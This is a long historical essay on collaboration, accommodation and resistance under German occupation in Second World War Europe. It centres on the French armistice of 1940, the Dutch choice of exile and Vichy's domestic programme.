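# Collaboration and accommodation under German occupation in Second World War Europe

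## How Germany ruled the countries it occupied, and what counts as collaboration

Nazi Germany occupied most of continental Europe during the Second World War, and almost everywhere part of the existing society kept working under German rule. Ministers negotiated with German envoys, civil servants kept their jobs, and factories filled German orders. Some people fought the occupier, and a few joined it out of conviction. Historians describe this conduct as collaboration, accommodation or resistance, and still disagree about the boundaries between them.

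Germany had absorbed Austria in 1938 and the Czech lands in March 1939 without a war. On 1 September 1939 it invaded Poland, which it divided with the Soviet Union. It attacked Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940. Denmark surrendered the same day, while fighting in Norway went on until June. On 10 May the German army attacked the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. The Dutch forces surrendered after four days and the Belgian army before the end of the month. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Yugoslavia and mainland Greece fell in April 1941. On 22 June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and by the end of the year it held the Baltic states, Belarus and most of Ukraine. According to Grigg's *Vichy-washies* (1982), this empire had 260 million subjects at its height, twice the population of the United States at the time.

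In most occupied countries, the summer of 1940 did not produce broad defiance, although national unity and support for leaders often rise after an attack or in a crisis, as they did in the United States after 11 September 2001. Political scientists call this the rally effect. The historian István Deák, in *Collaboration*, describes both active collaborators and active resisters as small minorities, with the vast majority somewhere in between. The French did rally, but to Marshal Philippe Pétain, the eighty-four-year-old hero of the First World War who had asked Germany for terms.

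The flight of a country's leaders did not settle the matter either. Johannes Houwink ten Cate, in *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, counts twelve governments that had to choose between exile and some arrangement with Hitler, and nine of them went to London. Belgium is among the other three only because its king chose German captivity; its cabinet also reached London. A government in exile, meaning a legal government that leaves an occupied country and continues the war from abroad, could keep ships, soldiers and colonies in the fight. But the mayors, judges, policemen and ministry clerks were still there when the Germans arrived, and somebody had to decide what they would do under occupation.

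### The forms of German rule

What they could do depended partly on the kind of occupation, and Germany had no uniform system. The Slovenian historian Boris Mlakar sorts the territories into three groups: those Germany annexed, those under civilian administration and those under the army. This groups Denmark with central Poland, although their occupations were very different. Denmark kept its king, parliament and cabinet, and for three years Germany dealt with them through its Foreign Office, as Grigg points out, rather than through a general or a commissioner answering to Hitler. France does not fit well either. The Armistice Museum's *The 1940 Armistice clauses* (2018) explains that the armistice divided France along a demarcation line, with German troops in the north and a free zone under French government in the south, and let it keep its navy and empire. It is therefore more useful to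 distinguish five forms of occupation.

| Form of rule | Who governed | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| Annexation | German regional party leaders, under German law | Western Poland, Luxembourg, Alsace and part of Lorraine, the Belgian border districts of Eupen and Malmedy, northern Slovenia |
| Military administration | A German general and his staff, mostly through local officials | Belgium with two departments of northern France, the occupied zone of France, Serbia, parts of Greece |
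| Civilian commissioner | A German civilian responsible to Hitler, above whatever remained of the native administration | Norway, the Netherlands, central Poland, the Baltic states with Belarus, Ukraine |
| Supervised native government | The country's own cabinet, under the eye of a German envoy | Denmark until August 1943 |
| Partly unoccupied state | The French government at Vichy, with its own territory in the south | France until November 1942 |

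Vichy is the usual name for Pétain's authoritarian French government, which was based in the town of Vichy from 1940 to 1944. In principle, its authority also extended to the occupied north, so French prefects there answered to both Vichy and the Germans.

In the west especially, Germany relied on indirect rule, in which native authorities do most of the governing under the occupier's supervision. This saved German manpower, and local officials knew where the grain and the tax registers were. Lammers's *Collaboreren op niveau*, a Dutch comparison of occupation regimes, classifies them by the highest level of native authority the Germans worked through, which could be the government itself, senior civil servants and leading businessmen, or only local and regional officials. Denmark belongs at the top of that scale. The Netherlands and Belgium, whose cabinets had left, belong in the middle,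 and in much of the occupied east the Germans wanted no native official above a town mayor.

The Nazis mostly did not give these posts to local fascists, at least at first. The historian David Alegre, interviewed by Lima (2023) in *Collaborators of the New Order*, gives a practical reason: established elites had standing and resources, while German officials saw the fascist parties as discredited gangs. Berlin valued a smoothly running economy more than a sympathetic minister whom nobody obeyed. This is why the history of collaboration includes so many lawyers, bankers and career civil servants.

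### The law that kept officials at work

Those civil servants also had a legal argument for staying, based on Article 43 of the regulations attached to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, the treaty that governed military occupation. Once an occupier holds power, the article obliges it to restore and ensure public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting, "unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country."

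Dinstein (2011), in *The maintenance of law and order in occupied territories*, notes that this familiar English wording is a translation and that the French text is the binding one. The French text refers to public order and public life, so Sassoli (2005), in *Legislation and Maintenance of Public Order and Civil Life by Occupying Powers*, reads the duty as covering civil life and public welfare, including food supply, hospitals and schools as well as policing.

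Aviel Roshwald's *Initial Choices and Conditions* follows the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti in describing occupation as a kind of stewardship. Sovereignty stays with the defeated country's own government, wherever that government may be. The occupier exercises its functions until a peace treaty settles the matter, and must do so under the existing laws. Officials could therefore reason that the law in their town was still their country's law, and that if they resigned, a German or a local Nazi would apply it instead. By staying, they could tell themselves, they served the public and conceded nothing about who owned the country. The Dutch government had written instructions on this basis before the war, and a cabinet minister in London and a civil servant in The Hague could both believe they were doing their duty.

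Article 43 gave people a respectable reason to stay at work, but the argument based on it had weaknesses. The article binds the occupier, not a stationmaster or a judge, and gives no guidance on when to stop working. Deák reads Articles 42 and 43 together as outlining a duty of citizens to obey as long as the occupier controlled the territory and kept to the convention, but that condition failed early, and no court was sitting to declare this. Benvenisti's own, more fundamental criticism is that the drafters of 1907 assumed an army's business could be kept apart from the daily life of civilians. In a total war, the same railway carries potatoes, troops and coal for arms factories, so an official who keeps it running to deliver food also helps the army and the arms factories.

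### Drawing the line

Before the war, "collaboration" was a harmless word for joint authorship or scientific partnership. Digeser (2022), in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*, traces how that changed. The French armistice required French administrators to collaborate with the German military authorities, and in October 1940, just after meeting Hitler, Pétain announced on the radio that he was entering on the path of collaboration. He hoped for something like partnership, but Hitler wanted obedience and loot. By 1944 the word had become an accusation, and calling somebody a collaborator still condemns them as well as describing what they did. It is also unclear how minor an act can be and still count as collaboration. Digeser asks whether the word covered saluting, reporting a crime or negotiating for more rations, and doubts that further facts would settle such cases.

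Historians have therefore looked for narrower terms. Accommodation means adjusting to an occupier's power and meeting its demands without sharing its aims. The Swiss historian Philippe Burrin popularized the term in the study of France. He thought it wrong to speak of collaboration when ordinary people were concerned only with getting by, since they had to find food, faced an uncertain future and did not agree even on what the national interest was. He reserved "collaboration" for those who sought an understanding with Germany as a matter of politics. The Publishers Weekly review *France Under the Germans* summarizes his book as saying that most French people chose accommodation, sometimes at a profit.

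Many Luxembourgers accommodated the occupation by joining a pro-German mass movement, but their membership was poor evidence of what they wanted. The German governor had set up the movement and let people understand that their jobs depended on joining. By May 1942 it had 84,000 members, though researchers cited by Mlakar estimate that little more than 5 percent joined from conviction. When the governor held a referendum meant to confirm that Luxembourgers were Germans, 98 percent of respondents gave their nationality and language as Luxembourgish, and he had to annul it.

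The standard distinction between collaboration by governments and by convinced supporters comes from the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, who proposed it in 1968. State collaboration is a government's or administration's deliberate cooperation with the occupier for its own purposes. In Hoffmann's account, as Barbara Lambauer summarises it in the online encyclopedia EHNE, it grows out of necessity and rests on interests that both sides share, such as public order and a working economy. Vichy is the model case. Collaborationism is support for the occupier out of shared ideology, and it usually came from fascist parties and volunteers. The distinction is needed because, as Deák observes, counting only those who wanted to serve the German cause as collaborators would exclude Pétain and his prime minister Pierre Laval, who were working for a French place in a German Europe. The line between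 the two categories is not sharp, however, since many of the most extreme collaborationists also thought of themselves as patriots.

Resistance, finally, is deliberate action against the occupier, armed or unarmed, that puts the person acting at some risk. The definition includes risk because without it, a farmer who handed over his oldest horse to the German army would count as a resister, and so would most people in occupied Europe.

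Werner Rings, a journalist and historian who had left Germany in 1933 and become Swiss, cut the material differently. His *Life with the Enemy*, which appeared in German in 1979, has four grades of collaboration, which Houwink ten Cate lays out with examples:

- Neutral collaborators adapted because life had to go on. Most civil servants, workers and farmers belong here.
- Tactical collaborators went through the motions of cooperation while unwilling to help Germany. Rings puts the Danish government here, and many of the Jewish councils that the Germans set up.
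- Conditional collaborators accepted part of Nazi ideology and wanted something for their own country in return.
- Unconditional collaborators identified with Nazi Germany completely. On average they had the support of fewer than 2 percent of the population.

The scheme separates motives well and shows that some unlikely people shared them. Anton Mussert, the leader of the Dutch Nazi party, counts as only a conditional collaborator because he did not want the Netherlands to become a German province. Hoffmann's distinction would make him a collaborationist. Rings's bottom grade is too broad. He concluded that most Europeans had collaborated, and Kirkus Reviews, in a hostile notice of his book *Life with the Enemy*, replied that this is true only if going along counts as collaborating, which no responsible historian had ever denied people did. The objection seems right. A term that covers both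 a baker in Lyon and a volunteer on the eastern front explains very little about either, and "accommodation" is the better word for the baker. The tactical grade is also hard to apply because it depends on what a minister privately intended, and after the war ministers all claimed that they had intended to obstruct.

A railway clerk who goes on selling tickets and drawing up timetables in 1940 is engaged in accommodation, which Article 43 comfortably covers. If two years later he draws up the timetable for a train that carries Jews to a camp, his motives may be unchanged, and by motive this is still accommodation, but he is now contributing to murder. The terms classify conduct by its purpose, not by the harm it did, so calling his work accommodation does not acquit him. If he also copies the timetable for the British, that is resistance, and he may do both on the same afternoon.

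A police chief has less choice, because he cannot avoid the Germans. He is accommodating while he hunts burglars, but he takes part in state collaboration when he arrests refugees whose arrest his government has offered the Germans in the hope of keeping control of the police. These categories fit acts at a given date far better than whole lives, since the same person may later act differently. The Paris police had served the occupation for years, but they were at the front of the fighting against the Germans when the Americans approached in the summer of 1944. Deák notes that French courts later acquitted senior officers who had delivered thousands of Jews, and that the government decorated some of them for heroism in the resistance.

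Volunteers for the Waffen-SS, the armed force of Himmler's SS, could not claim that they were keeping essential services running at home, but their mixed motives still make them hard to classify. Fewer than half of the Dutch volunteers joined for ideological reasons, according to research that Houwink ten Cate reports, and Alegre's list of recruits includes unemployed workers, mercenaries and men on the run from the police. A man who enlisted for the pay is not, strictly, a collaborationist. But the same body of research includes volunteers' diaries that describe the killing of Jews in the language of their German superiors, whatever the writers said in their memoirs, so some evidently adopted the ideology after enlisting.

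### How the picture changed after the war

For about two decades after 1945, few people wanted such fine distinctions. From Italy to Poland, the official story was that the nation had resisted, apart from a handful of traitors. The governments that returned from London needed legitimacy, and gratitude to foreign armies gave people little reason for national pride. Where Communists, socialists and conservatives shared power after the liberation, Deák argues, their coalitions also depended on treating the people as a whole as innocent and the old elite as guilty. One harm of this story was that it counted the murdered Jews among the patriots and antifascist martyrs. Even Jiří Menzel's sly film *Closely Watched Trains* (1966), about ordinary people getting by in the occupied Czech lands, ends with a young railwayman blowing up a German train, although the Czech resistance blew up very few, if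 any.

The trials reinforced the same story. According to Houwink ten Cate, Norway punished about 1,400 people per 100,000 inhabitants, the Netherlands 1,200, Belgium nearly 1,000, and France and Denmark about 300 each. These figures can't be used to rank countries by how much they collaborated, because each country used its own definition. The Dutch courts, for example, targeted people who had publicly sided with the enemy, so ordinary members of the Nazi party went on trial while contractors who had grown rich on German orders often did not.

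People began to question the story around 1970. Marcel Ophuls's documentary *The Sorrow and the Pity* showed French audiences a provincial town that had mostly made do, and in 1972 the American historian Robert Paxton argued that the French had proposed collaboration and Hitler had eventually rejected it. Historians then turned from cabinets to town halls, firms and households. Robert Gildea found that people in the Loire valley had lived by unwritten rules. They could drink with a German in a bar but not invite him home, and a firm could take a German army contract as long as the owner did not drive the workers too hard. In Belgium, the first overview of official complicity in the persecution of the Jews came out only in 2007. Philip Morgan concludes in his comparative study of western Europe that most people take the path of least resistance when they have few chances of meaningful opposition.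 Waxman (2018) reviews the study with approval in *Hitler’s Collaborators*.

That conclusion describes compliance better than it explains it, because the easiest course was different in Copenhagen, Vichy and Warsaw. Historians offer five main explanations. The first is that leaders made terms because Germany seemed to have won the war, most obviously in France in June 1940. A second, less charitable explanation, also drawn from France, is that the men who collaborated saw the occupation as a chance to defeat their opponents at home. Third, defenders of the Danish and Belgian authorities hold that cooperation protected the population from something worse. A fourth motive, which seems more mundane, comes from the Netherlands, where officials believed it was their job to keep the state running. The fifth explanation is that German plans for Poland, Norway and the Baltic countries determined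 whether accommodation was possible there.

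## The view that leaders accommodated because Germany seemed to have won

The first explanation is that leaders accommodated Germany because they expected it to win. A government that believed this had little to gain by fighting on and much to lose in the peace settlement, so it sought the best terms it could get while it still had something to offer. This reasoning didn't require admiration for the Nazis, and the events of May and June 1940 made a German victory easy to believe in. According to Chemins de mémoire, the French government's remembrance site, France lost nearly 60,000 dead and 1.8 million prisoners in less than six weeks. The Soviet army was the only other one on the continent that might have stopped Germany, and the Soviet Union was then Germany's partner.

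### The French cabinet crisis of June 1940

France is the best case for this view because its leaders had an alternative and argued about it for days. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, argued that France had lost a battle but could still win the war, and he wanted to carry on fighting from overseas. On 10 June, the day the cabinet left Paris, he promised in *The President of the French Council of Ministers (Reynaud) To President Roosevelt* (Reynaud, 1940) that the French would fight in front of Paris and behind it, then in one of their provinces, and if necessary from North Africa. The plan had some basis, since France had a large navy and an empire that the German army could not reach, and the Dutch government had left for London a month earlier.

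Reynaud had weakened his own position in May when, to win over the political right, he made Marshal Pétain his deputy and gave command of the army to General Maxime Weygand, who had never hidden his dislike of parliamentary government. Aviel Roshwald recounts in *Initial Choices and Conditions* that Weygand committed everything to a last defensive line north of Paris and refused to plan a withdrawal to North Africa or hold back troops for one. When the line broke, he became the most forceful advocate of an armistice. By then his decisions had made it much harder to fight on from North Africa.

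On 13 June Winston Churchill met Reynaud at Tours. Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, read the British minutes the same day. He reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that Reynaud said the army might refuse to fight within hours, and that his ministers wanted Britain to release France from its promise not to make a separate peace. Churchill answered that Hitler could not win without defeating Britain, and that Germany could never survive with both the British and French fleets against it. He also warned that if France made peace, it might one day starve under a British blockade. Kennedy's account is a second-hand report of a British record, and Churchill complained in the Commons on 25 June that the French government's version of the talks did not match the facts (Hansard, 1940). Still, the account shows that Reynaud had heard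 the opposite forecast from his ally three days before his cabinet decided.

By this point Reynaud was relying entirely on the United States. In a second message to Roosevelt, on 14 June, Reynaud (1940) wrote that generals were now commanding battalions. Kennedy concluded from the minutes that the French would give up unless America declared war, which Roosevelt could not promise.

The French could end the fighting in France in two ways. The army could capitulate while the government went abroad and stayed at war, or the government could sign an armistice, which would commit the whole state, including its ships and colonies. Reynaud proposed that the army capitulate. Weygand was outraged and treated the idea as an attack on the army's honour. On 16 June Pétain supported Weygand in cabinet, arguing that leaders who left would be deserting and that their duty was to stay and obtain an armistice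 to relieve the population. Britain made a last-minute offer of full political union with France, but one minister, Jean Ybarnegaray, replied that he would rather see France become a Nazi province than a British dominion. Reynaud was in a minority and resigned the same day. Pétain replaced him and asked Germany for terms.

The next day, before any terms had arrived, Pétain announced on the radio that the time for combat was over. This undercut the commanders of the navy and the air force, who had been more willing than Weygand to continue from overseas. On 21 June twenty-seven members of parliament sailed for North Africa on the liner *Massilia*, with the new government's permission. The government then changed its mind, arrested them on arrival and accused them of desertion.

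Pétain's argument in cabinet was mostly about the millions of refugees on the roads and the soldiers still dying, and it did not depend on predicting how the war would go. But the case for an armistice rather than a capitulation rested on the prediction that the war was nearly over. If it was, France would spend a few uncomfortable months under the armistice terms and then negotiate a peace, but if Britain held out for years, the French would spend those years paying for an occupying army while their prisoners stayed in German camps.

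### What the fleet and the empire bought

On 21 June, the Irish envoy in France, Seán Murphy (1940), predicted harsh terms in *Confidential report from Seán Murphy to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*. He expected that France would have to surrender part of its empire and part of its fleet. He also thought that Pétain had probably failed in his main aim, since the Germans would overrun most of the country before any agreement on terms.

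The armistice signed the next day was milder than that, since it left France its fleet, its colonies and the southeastern two-fifths of its territory. Roshwald attributes this leniency to what France could still do. Germany had beaten the French army but could not reach Algiers or the warships. If the terms were intolerable, the French government could still follow Reynaud's plan, and Britain would gain a second navy and a chain of bases around the Mediterranean. Hitler left part of France unoccupied to keep that government in the country. He occupied the zone in November 1942, when the Allies landed in North Africa and Vichy no longer had anything to withhold.

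Germany's decision to leave part of France unoccupied supports the idea that both sides were calculating. It also shows that France was less helpless than advocates of an armistice claimed, because Germany would not have made this concession to a country with nothing left to fight with.

Britain objected most to the terms for the French fleet. The proposed terms recalled all warships to ports in France, except those needed in the colonies. The British government thought that this put the fleet entirely at German command and that no German promise could be relied on, according to instructions to its ambassador that Kennedy passed on to Washington. The French foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, had already promised that the enemy would never get the ships, but Biddle reported on 18 June, in *The Deputy Ambassador in France (Biddle) to the Secretary of State*, that Baudouin would not say they would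 join the British. Admiral François Darlan, the head of the navy, told the American ambassador that he had ordered his officers to sink any ship the Germans tried to seize.

On 3 July the Royal Navy attacked the French squadron at Mers el-Kébir in Algeria, before Churchill's government knew whether the French would obey. The attack killed almost 1,300 sailors. Vichy had broken its promise to Britain two weeks earlier, and it could now tell the French that Britain had deserved this.

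### De Gaulle's opposite forecast

Charles de Gaulle was a recently promoted general who had been in Reynaud's government for less than two weeks when it fell. He flew to London on 17 June and spoke on the BBC the following evening. In a second broadcast, on 22 June, he gave three reasons for continuing the war: honour, good sense and the higher interest of the country. The appeal to honour concerned France's promise to Britain, while the other two reasons depended on a forecast of how the war would end. De Gaulle argued that France still had its empire and its allies, and that this was the beginning of a world war in which the combined resources of Germany's enemies would prevail. If he was right, making peace now meant leaving the winning side.

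De Gaulle's forecast was right, but it was bolder than it looks today. The United States and the Soviet Union were not at war with Germany and wished to stay out. Few people in France heard his broadcasts, and fewer wanted to follow him. The Irish government memorandum *Weekend Developments in the War Situation*, published in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, notes that Weygand dismissed him from the army and ordered him home.

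After the war, Weygand defended the army's choice in almost the same words, citing honour and the higher interest of the country. The two men understood honour differently, but much of their disagreement about the national interest was over how likely Germany was to win, as one would expect if accommodation was a bet on the outcome of the war.

### Montoire

For the first few months Vichy did little more than keep to the armistice. *The Chargé in France (Matthews) to the Secretary of State* reports that in September Baudouin told American reporters that France owed Germany scrupulous compliance with the armistice terms and owed England silence. Pétain went further on 24 October, when he met Hitler at Montoire, two days after his deputy Pierre Laval had done the same.

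According to DBNL's *Pétain houdt de boot af*, a Dutch account of the meeting, Hitler asked for French troops in Africa and French submarines to be used against Britain. He said France would have to pay reparations but could share in the spoils once Britain was beaten. Pétain agreed to cooperation in principle but stalled, pleading his country's exhaustion and asking for the return of the prisoners.

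Pétain announced the policy on the radio on 30 October. In the text reproduced on the French teaching page *Le régime de Vichy*, he says it might bring better conditions for the prisoners, lower occupation costs, a more open demarcation line and easier food supplies. This is a clear example of state collaboration. Apart from a general promise to relieve suffering, he listed practical concessions that a government would want if it expected to live beside a victorious Germany for a long time.

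It got very little. The Irish envoy, Murphy (1940), reported from Vichy on 18 November, in *Code telegram from Seán Murphy to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*, that the meetings had surprised even members of the government and that the public was uneasy because nothing tangible had followed. In Washington the French ambassador told the under secretary of state, Sumner Welles, that Germany had never even suggested peace terms. According to *The Chargé in France (Murphy) to the Secretary of State*, Laval confirmed this in December to the American chargé d'affaires, Robert Murphy, saying that he and Hitler had never discussed the eventual peace, even in the most preliminary way, but that he was convinced Hitler was too astute to want to ruin France.

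Vichy was therefore betting both that Germany would win and that a victorious Germany would treat France well in return for its help. In 1940 there was plenty of evidence that Germany would win, but Laval could support the second assumption only with his own opinion of Hitler.

### The bet as a calculation

The logic can be written as a simple choice. Let p be a leader's believed chance that Germany wins. Let G be what the country gains by having resisted if Germany loses, and C what it suffers for having resisted if Germany wins, each compared with having accommodated. Resisting pays when

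(1 − p) × G > p × C, which is the same as p < G / (G + C).

In an example with invented numbers, a leader who resists gains 4 if Germany loses the war and loses 6 if Germany wins. Resistance is then the better choice only when p, the chance of a German victory, is below 0.4. A leader who puts p at 0.9 weighs an expected gain of 0.4 against an expected loss of 5.4 and seeks terms. One who puts it at 0.3 weighs 2.8 against 1.8 and fights on. In this example, a leader who thinks each side is equally likely to win still accommodates, so the explanation does not require leaders to have been certain of a German victory.

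Fighting on causes some harm whoever wins, such as the suffering of the refugees Pétain spoke of and the deaths of soldiers covering a retreat to the Mediterranean. If this immediate harm comes to 1 on the same scale, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.3. Much of the argument in the French cabinet was about harm of this kind, and a minister could vote for the armistice because of it while agreeing with de Gaulle about the odds.

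The calculation also leaves out a government's ability to change p. That was reasonable for Luxembourg, but France could change the odds. Suppose Germany's chance of winning is 0.5 without French help to Britain, and that French ships and bases would cut it to 0.35. Resistance is then the better choice (2.6 against 2.1), though a cabinet that considered only the 0.5 would have ruled it out. Churchill made this sort of argument at Tours about the two fleets. By accommodating, a power as large as France made the German victory it expected somewhat more likely.

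### What people believed about the outcome

This view depends on how likely leaders thought a German victory was (p). No one surveyed ministers in 1940, so the closest evidence is what they told foreign diplomats. Laval told Robert Murphy in December that he believed in a German victory "more and more". In another telegram, Murphy reported that Darlan had told an American diplomat that the Germans would probably win. Darlan did not expect Britain to collapse, but he was sure that it could never win on the continent. Roosevelt (1940) wrote in *President Roosevelt to the Appointed Ambassador to France (Leahy)* on 20 December that the French government was doing more for Germany than the armistice required because it believed that a German victory was inevitable and would ultimately benefit France. He also suspected some individuals of selfish motives.

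These statements are good evidence of what French leaders wanted Americans to think they believed. They date from six months after the armistice, when both men were already committed to the policy and had good reason to call it realistic. Darlan also said that he would prefer a German victory. He expected Britain to demand Madagascar and Dakar, and Germany to take only Alsace-Lorraine and the Cameroons from France. Someone who believed this would see little or no gain from resisting even if Germany lost, and would accommodate almost regardless of Germany's chances of winning, so Darlan's forecast of who would win may have had little to do with his choice.

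Investors had less reason to pretend, since a wrong forecast cost them money. In *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, Frey and Kucher (2000) studied the prices of government bonds on the Swiss exchange, which Switzerland left free of controls during the war. Because the bonds were denominated in Swiss francs, a government could not shrink the debt by printing its own money, so prices mainly reflected whether investors expected it to pay. Frey and Kucher moved a 36-month window along the monthly prices and tested each window for a lasting shift in a country's bonds that the movement of the whole market could not explain. This let them identify important dates from the price data instead of choosing them in advance.

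German bonds fell by 39 percent when the war broke out in September 1939. They returned to their prewar level after the victories of 1940 and began a lasting decline only in the second half of 1941. French bonds lost 31 percent of their value between the German attack and the resumption of trading, and Belgian bonds lost 35 percent. Investors had evidently become much more hopeful about Germany than they had been when it invaded Poland, as the first explanation would predict.

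The exchange closed from 10 May to 8 July 1940, and nobody traded French bonds there again until February 1941, so the series has no price for the weeks in which the French cabinet made its choice. The prices also cannot be converted into a value of p, because bondholders cared about repayment, and a negotiated peace would have suited them as well as a German triumph. Frey and Kucher suggest that German bonds recovered only to their prewar level because traders expected peace and a return to normal conditions.

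French bond prices are just as ambiguous, because they fit Pétain's forecast about as well as de Gaulle's. The bonds stayed above 20 percent of their face value throughout the war, which Frey and Kucher interpret as surprising confidence that France would re-emerge as an independent country. But a France that had accepted a place in a German-dominated Europe might also have paid its creditors, and Vichy kept paying interest until November 1942.

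Market prices are still useful evidence of what contemporaries expected. In *Using Financial Markets to Analyze History*, Frey and Waldenström (2007) added prices from Stockholm and found that contemporaries had partly anticipated the invasion of Norway. For 1940, bond prices suggest only that investors thought Germany was doing well and had not given up on France.

### Why the Dutch saw the same defeats and chose exile

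The main objection to this view is that Queen Wilhelmina and the Dutch cabinet went to London and stayed in the war. They had watched the same campaign as the French leaders and had lost their own country in four days. If the expected outcome had determined what leaders did, the Dutch would have asked for terms even sooner than the French.

Some members of the Dutch government in exile shared Pétain's forecast, including the prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer. He thought that Germany's victories were probably irreversible and wanted to negotiate a compromise. The queen and most of the ministers overruled him, and she accepted his resignation in August 1940. In February 1941 he returned to the occupied Netherlands through Portugal, and his former colleagues denounced him as disloyal. The Dutch government thus rejected a compromise even though its prime minister held the belief that is supposed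 to explain the French armistice.

Roshwald compares the two countries to find out why. One difference was unity among the parties. Most of the large Dutch parties belonged to the governing coalition or supported it, so a minister with doubts had no credible rival leader to back. Reynaud led a weak centrist coalition, the latest of several, and the right was still furious about the left's election victory of 1936. When his ministers lost faith in him, they could turn to Pétain, a national hero who was already in the cabinet.

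The Dutch and French armies also behaved differently. The Dutch commander, General Henri Winkelman, fought on for a couple of days after the queen and cabinet had left, then capitulated when the position was hopeless. Reynaud wanted Weygand to do the same, but Weygand regarded the army as the true embodiment of the nation and obeyed politicians only conditionally. Roshwald hypothesizes that officers of a small country may have found it easier than those of a great power to admit defeat by Germany.

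Legitimacy was also a factor. In a heated exchange on 15 June, Weygand told Reynaud that the Dutch example did not apply to France, because a queen represented her country through a dynasty, while the Republic had gone through a hundred prime ministers in seventy years. The French president, Albert Lebrun, supported Reynaud but had no more influence over Weygand than Reynaud did. Roshwald suggests that a monarch who wanted to leave might have made Weygand less stubborn.

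The Dutch also had prewar instructions for an occupation, under which the head of state and cabinet were to go abroad, so anyone who opposed exile had to argue against the default. France had prepared for a long war behind fortifications and had no plan for a rout. Even so, the Dutch outcome owed something to luck. German airborne troops landed near The Hague to capture the royal family and failed. The queen boarded a British destroyer hoping to join Dutch forces in the southwest, and ended up in London only because the Germans were advancing too fast. By the time de Geer reopened the question of exile, the cabinet was already in England, and going back would have been far harder than staying.

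The objection shows that the forecast of a German victory did not alone determine what governments did, though it could still have mattered. Roshwald compares France and the Netherlands, which differed in several ways at once. Nearly all of those differences pushed in the same direction, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. The two governments also faced different choices. The French cabinet was deciding whether to bargain with a victor who had strong reasons to be generous, while the Dutch ministers had left before they could find out what terms their country might get.

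The Dutch arrangement also reduced the expected harm of going into exile. Because the senior civil servants stayed in their posts, people hoped the queen could leave without abandoning the population to direct German administration. In the illustration above, if this lowers the loss from resisting from 6 to 2, the threshold for accommodating rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. A Dutch minister and a French one could then both put the chance of a German victory at 0.6, yet the Dutch minister would sail for England and the French one would ask for an armistice.

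The expectation of a German victory mattered only in combination with what leaders thought they stood to gain and lose, which in France depended on their politics. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018) argue that the international situation and domestic political competition kept French nationalism from producing wholesale resistance. That competition was already visible in the cabinet in June 1940. Weygand and Pétain blamed the Republic for the defeat, and Reynaud wanted to move the Republic's government to North Africa.

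## The view that collaborators used the occupation against domestic opponents

The second explanation treats those domestic politics as the main cause of French collaboration. The right had lost the election of 1936, and the defeat of 1940 gave it a state that it could rebuild without asking the voters. To keep that state, it had to cooperate with Germany. On this view, the Germans mattered mostly because they had brought down the Republic, and the French themselves were responsible for much of what followed.

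### The quarrels of the 1930s

On 6 February 1934 thousands of members of right-wing leagues and veterans' organisations marched on the Chamber of Deputies in Paris, hoping to bring down a centre-left government. The police opened fire. Fourteen demonstrators died and 236 were wounded, according to *The influence of heroic networks*, an account by the economists Cagé, Grosjean and Jha of how veterans shaped French politics. The government resigned the next day. The left called the riot an attempted coup, while the right mourned the dead as martyrs.

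Two years later the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and centre-left Radicals, won the parliamentary election. Léon Blum became the first Socialist and the first Jewish prime minister of France. Workers occupied their factories, and Blum's government gave them paid holidays and a forty-hour week. Many employers thought a revolution was starting. A secret society called the Cagoule, or hood, plotted against the Republic and murdered several people.

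Pétain had mostly kept out of party politics, but two days before the second round of the 1936 election he gave a front-page interview to *Le Journal*. He warned of socialism, held up Italy and Germany as examples, and praised the Croix-de-Feu, the largest of the veterans' leagues. Jean Ybarnegaray, the minister who in June 1940 preferred a Nazi province to a British dominion, was a leading figure in the party that grew out of that league.

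These quarrels also changed the right's views on foreign policy. French conservatives had traditionally been the anti-German party, but by 1938 many feared that a war with Germany would benefit only Stalin and the French Communists, and some had come to regard Blum as a more immediate enemy than Germany.

### The vote of 10 July 1940

On 10 July 1940 the French deputies and senators met in the casino at Vichy and voted by 569 to 80 to give Pétain's government full powers to write a new constitution. The text provided for the nation to ratify the constitution, but this never happened. The next day Pétain made himself head of state and adjourned parliament until further notice. Pierre Laval had organised the vote and spent days canvassing members, telling them that Germany would treat France better if its institutions looked more like those of its conquerors. The armistice did not require these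 changes, and no German had asked for them.

The July 1940 vote to give Pétain full powers is weaker evidence of right-wing revenge than it first appears. The Chamber was still the one elected in 1936 with a Popular Front majority, and more Socialists voted for full powers than against them. The Communists were absent because the Republic had banned their party in 1939, after the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, and the members of parliament who had sailed to North Africa on the *Massilia* were also absent. Many of those present were frightened and exhausted, and in voting to let Pétain, an admired old soldier, draft a constitution, they did not necessarily endorse the one they got. The government's use of its powers is better evidence of who benefited.

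### The National Revolution

Pétain's government called its programme the National Revolution. It promised order, piety, large families and a return to the land, and it replaced the Republic's motto of liberty, equality and fraternity with "Work, Family, Fatherland". *The Making of Resistance Heroes* (Waechter, 2024) describes how the new authorities built a personality cult around Pétain to comfort a shaken population. The programme was never very coherent. Traditionalists wanted a France of villages and craftsmen, while the regime's engineers wanted modern industry, and shared slogans hid this disagreement until officials had to draft policy.

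The government found it much easier to agree on its enemies. In the second half of 1940 it did the following:

- On 17 July it restricted public employment to people with French fathers and gave ministers the power to dismiss officials.
- On 22 July it set up a commission to review every naturalisation since 1927. The commission eventually took citizenship from about 15,000 people.
- On 13 August it banned secret societies, which was aimed at the Freemasons, a pillar of the secular Republic.
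- On 3 October it adopted a statute that excluded Jews from most public offices, the officer corps, teaching, the press and the cinema.
- In November it dissolved the national trade union confederations and began to replace elected mayors with appointed ones in all but the smallest communes.

The statute on Jews is the best documented of these measures and the most disputed. A week earlier, the German military administration had issued an ordinance for the occupied zone that defined Jews mainly by religion. The French statute defined them by race and included people with only two Jewish grandparents if they had married a Jew. Some of Vichy's defenders later argued that ministers had legislated first to keep the Germans from doing so. That may have influenced some ministers, but on 7 October the government revoked the citizenship that most Algerian Jews had held since 1870, and there was no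 German army in Algeria. The argument also doesn't explain why Vichy applied the statute throughout the unoccupied zone or pursued Freemasons there. An essay published by the History News Network calls the persecution "homegrown", which is accurate for 1940.

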